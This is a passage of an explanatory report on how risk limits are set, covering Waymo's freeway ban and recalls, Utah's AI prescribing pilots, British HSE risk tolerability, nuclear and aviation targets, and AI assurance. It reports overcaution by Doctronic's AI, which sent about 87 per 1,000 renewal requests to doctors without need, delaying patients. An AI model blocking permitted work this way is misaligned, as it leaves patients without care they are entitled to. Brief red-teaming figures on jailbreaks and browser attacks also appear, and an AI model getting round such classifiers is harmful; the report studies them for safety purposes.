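Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

This is the rule of three, which also gives the earlier estimates of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of red-teaming and a 2.3% success rate for browser attacks.

Americans suffer about one road death per 74 million miles, according to Koopman and Widen. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 × 74 million, or 222 million miles, without a death. Each death along the way raises the requirement:

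| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than the US average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 222 million |
| 1 | 351 million |
| 2 | 466 million |
| 3 | 574 million |

Waymo has driven more than 222 million miles, but it doesn't publish deaths as a separate category. It includes them in "serious injury or worse", a category in which its cars had about three crashes, compared with a benchmark of 58. If even one of the three was fatal, 271 million miles are too few. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

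The mileage needed to show that driverless cars are safe enough depends on the standard they have to meet. Britain has about one death per 192 million miles, and showing that driverless cars match that rate would take 576 million miles without a death. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people would broadly accept driverless cars only if they were a hundred times safer than human drivers. Proving that against the American death rate would take 22 billion miles without a death, or more than a century at the roughly 200 million miles a year that Waymo was driving in early 2026.

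The rule also assumes that the miles are independent and that the system stays the same. Neither is quite true, because Waymo's cars all run similar software, which the company keeps updating. Koopman and Widen point out that one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before Waymo withdrew it, a common-cause failure that human drivers are unlikely to experience.

### The freeway ban

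In the spring, several robotaxis had already driven past ramp-closure signs and into sections of freeway closed for construction (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo paused freeway trips in several cities in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Until they had a software update, the cars would avoid highways, which could make passengers' trips longer (eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*).

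The problem came back after the cars returned to the freeways. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways.

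The DMV's main reason was that the cars kept driving into places where people were working. It said the latest case occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. It then paused freeway trips everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the cars had been using freeways in five of the company's 13 operating areas. Service on city streets continued.

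On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, one for driving into closed freeway lanes and one for mishandling manual traffic control (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). In the second case, the cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), the recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles, and one of the defects still had no fix at the end of the month.

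The 82% figure was a weak defence against the ban because it covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The lack of injuries was also weak evidence. If cars had entered closures 20 times without hurting anyone, the rule of three would still allow an injury risk of up to about 15% per entry. When three cars enter the same closure, they have probably made the same mistake for the same reason, so the next car with that software may well repeat it.

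### Fewer injuries, or no tolerance for certain failures

One test for a driverless fleet is whether it reduces injuries overall. This test gives every victim equal weight and shows the harm a ban can do. If every state had banned Waymo from all roads, and its passengers had switched to average human drivers, the published rates imply roughly 600 more injury crashes a year. Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which deploying slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones.

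The other test is whether the cars repeatedly do something dangerous that a competent driver wouldn't. Koopman and Widen give the example of a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that. They add that courts don't excuse negligence because of a good average, and that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They also object to moving risk from one group to another. In 2024 they named road workers among the groups that driverless cars might endanger, and people working behind traffic cones get little benefit from a robotaxi's good record at intersections.

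American vehicle regulators have mostly used this second test. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, and its main tool is the recall, which targets a specific defect regardless of the vehicle's overall crash rate. Waymo accepts the principle too. Favarò and colleagues say a company needs to examine both average outcomes and behaviour in single events, rather than choose between them.

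The DMV's decision fits that view fairly well. Banning Waymo only from freeways stopped the recurring failure and preserved most of the measured benefit, which comes from city streets. The repeated failure after a recall was also good evidence that Waymo's process for correcting mistakes had not worked in this case. But the ban carries some risk, because passengers who would have used a freeway now travel on other roads or with other drivers. Koopman and Widen note that death rates per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Nobody has published an estimate of how this shift affects the risk to Waymo's passengers.

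To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, but the DMV has not said publicly how much is enough. No test can prove that a car will never enter a closure. If the DMV accepted one entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo would need to show about 3,000 encounters without an entry. With its cars off the freeways, it would have to get most of those encounters from simulation, test tracks or cars with safety drivers.

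## Utah's AI prescribing pilot: removing human checks in stages

California makes companies test driverless cars with a safety driver before they test without one. Utah is taking a similar approach to AI that prescribes medicine, gradually removing doctors from the process. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic launched a pilot in which an AI renews clinicians' existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. On 5 October 2026, a start-up called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI assesses acne and issues new prescriptions.

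State law normally reserves both tasks for licensed professionals. Utah's AI policy office can suspend such a rule for one company for up to a year at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession also signs the agreement. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), suspends the rule but does not endorse the product. The state has therefore accepted the risk of a trial, and patients accept some of that risk when they enrol.

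### The layers around Nolla's AI

Patients pay for a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment.

The strongest safeguard is probably the short list of drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples, all applied to the skin. The AI may not prescribe anything taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, an effective acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The list limits the harm a mistake can do even when the AI has misjudged the patient, while most other layers make mistakes less likely.

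The system also has "hard stops", fixed rules that block some patients or send them to a doctor. These rules apply to patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a known reason to avoid a drug. Patients have weekly check-ins and can ask for a free video consultation with a doctor at any time.

Several of these rules depend on what patients report about themselves. A patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant will pass the AI's questions, and a doctor who reads the same answers will probably approve the prescription too. Adding a second doctor wouldn't help, because the missing information is a common cause of failure for all three checks.

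Doctors' review becomes lighter in three stages. The patient numbers come from KSL and the type of review from the state.

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two independent doctors approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Doctors review prescriptions every week, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Doctors check a monthly sample of at least 10% |

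To leave the first stage, a company needs doctors to agree with its AI at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops. As long as two doctors read every prescription, the AI can't save much of their time, so most of the savings depend on passing this test.

### What the first 600 patients can show

One hundred decisions are too few to measure agreement precisely. If doctors would agree with an AI 93% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 29% chance of scoring 95 or better out of 100. The state's general guidance for pilots of this kind calls for "hundreds of cases", which would reduce the influence of luck.

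The hard stops are more difficult to test because few patients trigger them. If one applicant in 20 should be stopped, the first 100 applicants include about five. An AI that catches all five could still have a miss rate as high as 45%. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and these could include many examples of each hard stop. But invented or old cases can't show how often real patients misunderstand a question or leave something out.

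In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions for 500 patients before a doctor has seen the prescriptions. Even if none of these patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000 people, by the rule of three used earlier for Waymo's fatal crashes. The 100 patients in the first stage add little to this evidence, because doctors could stop a bad prescription before it reached a patient.

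Doctors have prescribed these creams for decades, so there is no reason to expect 0.6% of patients to suffer serious harm from them. The pilot is too small to add much to that experience. For a new or dangerous drug, 500 uneventful cases would be weak evidence of safety.

### How late a sample finds a mistake

A weekly review can find a bad prescription within days, but the patient may have started using the drug by then. Monthly sampling is slower, and at the minimum rate it leaves nine in ten prescriptions unchecked. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check a random 100, they will miss an average of 90% of the mistakes, even if they recognise every one they see.

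| How often the AI makes a particular mistake | Chance that a month's sample contains one | Average wait for the first one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Under 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10 to 11 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Over 8 years |

Whatever the error rate, an average of nine faulty prescriptions go unchecked before one appears in the sample. This is tolerable for a mistake such as prescribing too strong a cream for dry skin, because the patient notices the irritation, reports it at a weekly check-in and stops using the cream. Sampling is also a reasonable way to notice a gradual decline in the AI's judgement, or a common mistake that begins after a software update.

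Reviewing records is a poor way to find rare mistakes, or harms that the records don't show. If the AI took another skin disease for acne and the patient then cancelled the subscription, a reviewing doctor would have only the original photographs and answers. The pilot depends on reports to catch sudden harm. A company must tell the state about a severe adverse event within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription. That rule could prevent a second injury but not the first, and only if the patient or another doctor connects the harm with the prescription.

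### A skin cream and a blood thinner

Manufacturers of medical devices usually manage such risks under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk, identifies the hazards and reduces each risk as far as its policy requires, first through safer design, then through protective measures, and then through warnings and training. Nolla's drug list resembles safer design, and its hard stops resemble protective measures.

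The manufacturer then compares the residual risk with its criteria. If a risk is still too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer can examine whether the medical benefits of the intended use outweigh it. The manufacturer must also judge the device's overall residual risk and keep collecting information after the sale. ISO 14971 sets no numerical limit, because a risk that would be unacceptable for a cosmetic product may be worth taking for a cancer treatment.

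The same error rate can therefore be acceptable for one drug and unacceptable for another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that prevent clots and strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 1% of prescriptions for each drug. The harm rates below are invented.

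| | Acne cream | Blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes that cause serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected serious harms | 0.1 | 5 |

The AI would have to make 50 times fewer mistakes with the blood thinner than with the cream, or one in 5,000 renewals, to keep serious harm as rare. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 renewals without a mistake.

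Caution also carries more risk with a blood thinner. Nolla's AI can refer uncertain cases to a doctor, and a few days' delay in treating acne does little harm. But a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting may have a stroke. A wide safety margin, which works well for the acne cream, is therefore dangerous for a blood thinner unless a doctor is available quickly.

The benefits depend on the patients. Suppose the AI prevents 200 of the 10,000 blood-thinner patients from running out, and one in 20 of those lapses would have caused serious harm. The AI then prevents ten serious harms and causes five, so using it is better than not. If the patients could all reach a doctor easily, the AI would prevent almost no serious harms and still cause five. The same product could pass a benefit-risk test for people in a remote county and fail it for people near a clinic. Age and health matter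 too, since the right dose of apixaban depends partly on weight and kidney function. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports similar concerns about drugs that need frequent dose changes.

Utah's AI office follows part of this reasoning, saying it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. For a pilot that renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement with doctors above 98% and later above 99%, compared with 95% for acne. Doctronic's original proposal listed agreement with doctors as a benchmark but set no minimum.

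The state has since tightened one part of Doctronic's test. Originally, doctors would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients in total, so the AI could have qualified mostly on cholesterol pills and then renewed blood thinners without a doctor's prior approval. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions. This is a clear improvement, but the groups may still be too broad, because the contract's drug list puts the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban in the same class as aspirin. Even 250 faultless renewals of only blood thinners would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%, far above one in 5,000.

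### Doctronic's first five months

The early results, published in May, come from Doctronic's own doctors and a small sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages that work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

- The AI recommended renewal in 720 cases. The first doctor agreed in about 655 of them and wanted more information in the other 65.
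- A second doctor thought about 43 of those 65 renewals were appropriate after all. In about 22 cases, neither doctor did.
- The AI sent the other 280 cases to a doctor, who considered about 87 of these referrals too cautious.

If the AI had worked alone, about 65 patients per 1,000 would have received a renewal that the first doctor questioned, including about 22 whose renewal the second doctor didn't find appropriate either. Many of these renewals would have been harmless. The state's early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the disagreements reported by then as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk" and says the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also says outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

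The first doctor approved 91% of the renewals, and at least one doctor approved 97%. The second figure is more favorable because Doctronic seeks a second opinion only when the first doctor objects, which can raise the approval rate but never lower it. To check for mistaken approvals as well as mistaken objections, a second doctor would also have to review some of the renewals that the first one approved.

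The unnecessary referrals are false blocks, and they delay patients' renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the earlier results will no longer describe the system in use, and doctors should go back to checking every renewal until there are new results.

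Under Doctronic's contract, doctors review every renewal for another 1,000 patients after the AI starts to act alone, before moving to a sample of 5% to 10%. Fierce Healthcare, however, reported a sample of only 10% for those 1,000 patients, who make up the second phase. If so, no doctor would check the renewals of about 900 of them.

### Whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes

All of this assumes that doctors notice when the AI is wrong. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, warned Utah's medical board about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested for this with 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The most experienced group graded about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The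 least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%.

One experiment on reading mammograms can't establish a miss rate for Utah's doctors, partly because checking a request for acne cream is a different task. But its result is consistent with the study of Claude Code users, who became less careful as they approved more commands. Doctors may also become less attentive as an AI improves, because they will see fewer mistakes. However, Doctronic's doctors questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything automatically.

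Automation bias also undermines the test for removing the doctors. If reviewers see the AI's recommendation before they decide, some will agree with its mistakes. Each of those agreements counts as evidence that the AI is ready to work alone, so careless reviewing would move it to the next stage sooner. The state could avoid this by having doctors decide some cases before they see the AI's answer. It could also insert prescriptions with known mistakes and publish how many the doctors caught.

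Another limitation is that doctors in the Doctronic pilot judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient on a blood thinner about unusual bruising, even a careful doctor might approve the renewal. To test the whole process, clinicians would need to interview some patients separately.

### Cheaper access and the objections of doctors

Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In its proposal to the state, the company reported that all but five Utah counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking a medicine they need, and a safety test that counts only the AI's mistakes leaves out that harm. For acne, the benefits are mostly convenience and a lower price, though dermatologists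 also gain some time to treat more serious disease.

So far this is more an argument than a finding. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had prioritized measuring safety. That order makes sense, but weighing benefits against risks requires evidence of both. Before the state lets the AI renew higher-risk drugs alone, it should have an estimate of how many lapses the AI prevents.

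The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after it went live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer about the risk then, but it didn't settle whether the later phases would be safe.

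The board may also be describing renewals as more careful than they usually are. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement even if it is less thorough than a good doctor. Doctronic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the state could check it by auditing a sample of ordinary renewals the same way as the AI's.

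*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. Doctronic's contract partly preserves this benefit by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. The commentary also criticised the pilot for having no planned independent evaluation and Doctronic for disclaiming liability in its terms of service. The state has since started an outside review of the data, and Nolla's contract forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm.

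Every prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name, including those that no doctor has read. The name provides less accountability than it appears to, because the state's licensing division agreed in Doctronic's contract not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI authorised. Injured patients can still sue, so the company has a financial reason to keep checking renewals after the state no longer requires doctors to review them.

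## Nuclear power and British workplace law: limits stated as numbers

British regulators state the highest yearly chance of death that an industry may normally impose on one person. By contrast, Waymo's criterion for releasing its software sets no numerical limit on risk, and Utah tests Nolla's AI mainly by how often doctors agree with it.

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the planning inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. Until then, people had mostly left experts to judge the size of industrial risks. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) gave figures that the public could dispute. It also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. People tolerate a risk when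 they live with it to get some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is.

### Three regions of risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the scheme to other industries. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and HSE doesn't usually press for more safeguards. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

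| Boundary | Yearly risk of death for one person | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most that workers should bear | 1 in 1,000 | About the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Most that a large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 | A proposal from a later inquiry, which HSE thought new plants could meet |
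| Top of the broadly acceptable region, for everyone | 1 in 1,000,000 | About the risk of electrocution at home |

HSE based these figures largely on risks that people already ran. This keeps the figures realistic, but it treats the risks miners and roofers put up with as evidence of what they should accept, even though some of them may have had little choice of work.

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one in 21,000 construction workers died at work, a risk about a twentieth of the limit, and in services the rate was one in 389,000. HSE treats the boundaries as guidelines, so most of the pressure on companies comes from the duty to keep reducing risks in the middle region.

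HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of the chemical and fuel plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Elected politicians therefore accepted the remaining risk on behalf of the people living nearby.

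### What a company must spend

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the legal test for "reasonably practicable", which dates from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a safeguard only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A safeguard is therefore still compulsory when the money, time and trouble somewhat outweigh the risk it averts.

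HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion. The checklist multiplies the number of casualties by the value of preventing each one, in 2003 prices, and by the chance of an explosion over those 25 years.

| Outcome | People | Value of preventing one | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
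| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE then multiplies the total by a disproportion factor, which is larger for greater risks. It thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the explosion risk. That would save 0.005 lives on average, so, leaving the injuries aside, the company would be paying £18.6 million per life saved, about fourteen times the official value.

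Suppose the only available safeguard costs £150,000, which is 16 times its benefit. HSE wouldn't regard that ratio as a compelling case for refusing the safeguard unless the company had already used pessimistic inputs, because the inputs to such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If explosions were three times as likely as estimated, the safeguard would cost only about five times its benefit.

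This duty requires more than the rule given earlier for when to stop adding AI safeguards. The fourth filter in that example, which cost about $1.5 million and averted $330,000 of damage, would be compulsory under a disproportion factor of 10. HSE also tells companies to count only their own costs, not the public's. That works well for a chemical plant, where the company pays for most safeguards. For an AI filter, it would leave out the time lost by wrongly blocked users, and so would justify more filtering than those users might want.

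Companies can't use a cost-benefit analysis to defend an intolerable risk or escape a specific legal requirement. They also can't use one to avoid established good practice, unless they have an alternative that is clearly at least as effective. HSE usually starts from good practice and doesn't need a calculation. For example, a dangerous machine needs a guard even if someone uses it for only five minutes.

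### American reactors and the aviation target

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. Instead of starting from the risks that workers accept, it compared reactors with the other dangers in people's lives. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, a survey of national nuclear targets, give the two goals:

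- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

These come to about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death within a mile of the site boundary, and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer within ten miles. The figures imply baseline annual death rates of about one in 2,000 Americans from other accidents and one in 500 from other cancers.

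Nobody can check such small risks by counting deaths around a power station, so the regulator mostly uses targets for the plant itself. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000 years. To meet the second target, a plant that only just met the first would need its containment and other late defences to prevent such a release in nine out of ten core-damage accidents. The targets apply to each reactor, so 100 reactors exactly at the core-damage target would together have about one core-damage accident a century.

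The target for the most critical aircraft systems is a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also describe this as a failure not expected "in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type". If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a system with a failure rate exactly at that limit would have about a 9% chance of at least one catastrophic failure across the fleet.

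The aviation target of one in a billion is per flight hour and the American core damage target of one in 10,000 is per year, so the 100,000-fold ratio between them overstates the difference in strictness. Over a year of 3,000 flight hours, the aviation target allows a failure probability of about three in a million, which is about 33 times stricter than the core damage target. The two events also differ in severity, since core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant.

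### What makes a number possible

Nuclear engineers estimate accident rates by listing the sequences of failures that could lead to a release and multiplying the probabilities in each sequence. HSE describes a sequence in which the pumps that normally supply cooling water fail, the reactor shuts down correctly, and the emergency pumps then fail to remove the remaining heat. If this sequence is more likely than 1 in 10 million a year, the assessor will probably insist on a second emergency system. Because a power cut could stop both systems, the assessor may also insist that one runs on electricity and the other on steam.

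Some invented numbers show why the type of pump matters. Suppose the normal supply fails once in ten years and each emergency system fails once in 1,000 demands. With one emergency system, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year. With two independent systems, it falls to 1 in 10 million, which meets the target. But if 10% of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too high. Because the target is a number, designers can tell that these shared failures are frequent enough to justify buying a different type of pump.

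Such calculations need records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and a design that changes slowly enough for old records to apply. They also need limits on what the plant must withstand. British inspectors, for instance, required modern plants to withstand any earthquake with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year.

Software has always fitted this scheme badly. In 1992 HSE thought one failure in 10,000 demands was the best reliability anyone could justifiably claim for safety-critical software. It insisted that new plants back up a computerised shutdown system with a simpler one built from conventional hardware.

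Testing can't establish the aviation figure either. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers rely instead on understanding how each part works, on strict development methods, and on designs in which no single fault can cause a catastrophe. The record supports this approach, as Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its specification.

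Someone must also be able to enforce a numerical limit. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies must then prove their products meet it. A nuclear operator that can't satisfy the regulator doesn't get a licence. AI developers, by contrast, mostly set their own level and judge for themselves whether they have met it.

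### Why the limits differ so much

People accept much larger risks when they choose them. HSE put the yearly risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit for someone who lives near a factory. The limit for workers falls in between because they have some choice and receive wages. It also matters who benefits. A dam endangers the people just below it, while much of the benefit goes to people further away.

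Many regulators also treat one accident that kills 100 people as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. The Dutch nuclear regulator puts this preference into a formula. For accidents that kill more than ten people, the yearly probability of *n* deaths must stay below

*1 / (1,000 × n²)*

An accident that kills 1,000 people must therefore be 100 times rarer than one that kills 100, although it kills only ten times as many.

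A limit can be even stricter when people dread the hazard or society has a choice about accepting it. British guidance sets the basic level for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people at 1 in 100,000 a year for each site, twenty times stricter than HSE's criterion for 50 deaths at a chemical site. HSE notes that people might fear radiation more than other dangers because they can't feel it, it causes cancer, and it can harm unborn children. Society also has some choice about whether to build nuclear plants, whereas many of the chemical sites already existed.

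Even for the same kind of accident, countries use different figures. The yearly core-damage figure is 1 in 10,000 in the United States and Japan, but 1 in a million in the Netherlands. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Gordon and colleagues say such differences often reflect the history of each country's regulation. Engineering alone can't easily explain a hundredfold gap between wealthy countries, so one country's figure can't simply serve as a scientific answer for another country or another technology.

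### Criticisms of numeric limits

HSE warned against taking an accident estimate such as "one in a million a year" literally, because engineers fill gaps in the data with judgment. In its view, the figure means roughly that the accident is a hundred times less likely than dying in a car crash this year. Such estimates are still useful, because applying the same method to two designs can show which one is safer and which part contributes most to the risk, even if both totals are wrong.

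Accidents that nobody thought of are a more serious problem, because a model counts them as zero. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the manufacturer had not properly addressed the failure of a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to gaps of this kind, in which engineers built the system as specified but the safety requirements had missed a danger. HSE replies that protections against expected accidents also help in unexpected ones. It concluded, again as a matter of judgment, that good design could keep human error and similar factors from raising the chance of a large release as much as tenfold.

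Value judgments can also be hard to see in a numerical limit. Britain's target for the radiation dose to people living near a nuclear site in normal operation starts from HSE's boundary of a one-in-a-million annual risk of death. Regulators assume that one sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of death, and that the risk stays proportional at tiny doses. Dividing one in a million by 5% per sievert gives a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical care, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

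The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written for the British government, calls this target far too cautious. It describes a ratchet in which each improvement becomes the next minimum. In 2006 regulators lowered the dose targets because the industry's average doses had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed. In one case, a reactor designer added expensive air filters that reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. Defenders reply that the target only tells inspectors when to stop asking for more, as the guidance intends, but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators treat it as a goal. The duty to reduce risk was supposed to include weighing costs, and this evidence suggests that the target has sometimes discouraged people from weighing them.

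The Taskforce also wants to replace the "gross disproportion" test with a simple proportionality test. A Supreme Court judge had already called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and has asked an expert panel to review how the nuclear industry applies HSE's scheme. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* objects that treating caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline for judging what is proportionate, and that ministers' "strategic direction" could weaken the regulators' independence.

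Risk can also be unfairly distributed even when the average is within the limit. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Britain each year, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some of the deaths were of tenants whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

### Why everyday AI testing falls short

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on the safety of critical systems for decades, argue that everyday methods of checking AI "do not scale in rigour" to such systems. Critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence, which a developer can't reach by running more of the same tests.

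They give two main reasons. The first is that engineers don't understand in detail how a trained model produces its answers, so they can't check its workings against a specification as they would an autopilot's. The second is that a general-purpose model is used in many different settings. An aircraft's engineers can list what might go wrong in flight, but a chatbot's developer doesn't know whether the next user wants a recipe or a drug dose. That leaves testing from outside, such as red-teaming, which they say gives very low confidence.

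The red-teaming of Anthropic's biology classifier could support a limit no stricter than about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. Red-teaming could never show that the classifier meets the aviation target, though it doesn't need to, because a jailbreak is much less serious than a plane crash.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the model with "guards", separate components simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. In 2024 they complained that the company and national safety frameworks they had examined did not mention such designs. Developers have since described many more layers, but a classifier only partly meets the recommendation because it is usually a trained model too. A network control that blocks all outside connections meets it better, as does a fixed list of drugs that ordinary software enforces. Engineers can test such guards against a clear rule without understanding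 the model, although they still have to look for ways around them.

A film recommender doesn't need this much assurance, since its mistakes hurt nobody. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale, and limits on individual risk don't handle that problem well. Suppose a chatbot gave each of 1.2 billion users a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. Each user's risk would be at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region, yet about 1,200 people would die each year. HSE recognises that a low risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total, but its numerical criterion for multiple deaths covers single accidents at major industrial sites. Anyone proposing a numeric limit for AI would have to decide how to count deaths that happen one at a time in different countries.

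## EU rules and company frameworks: who sets the acceptable level

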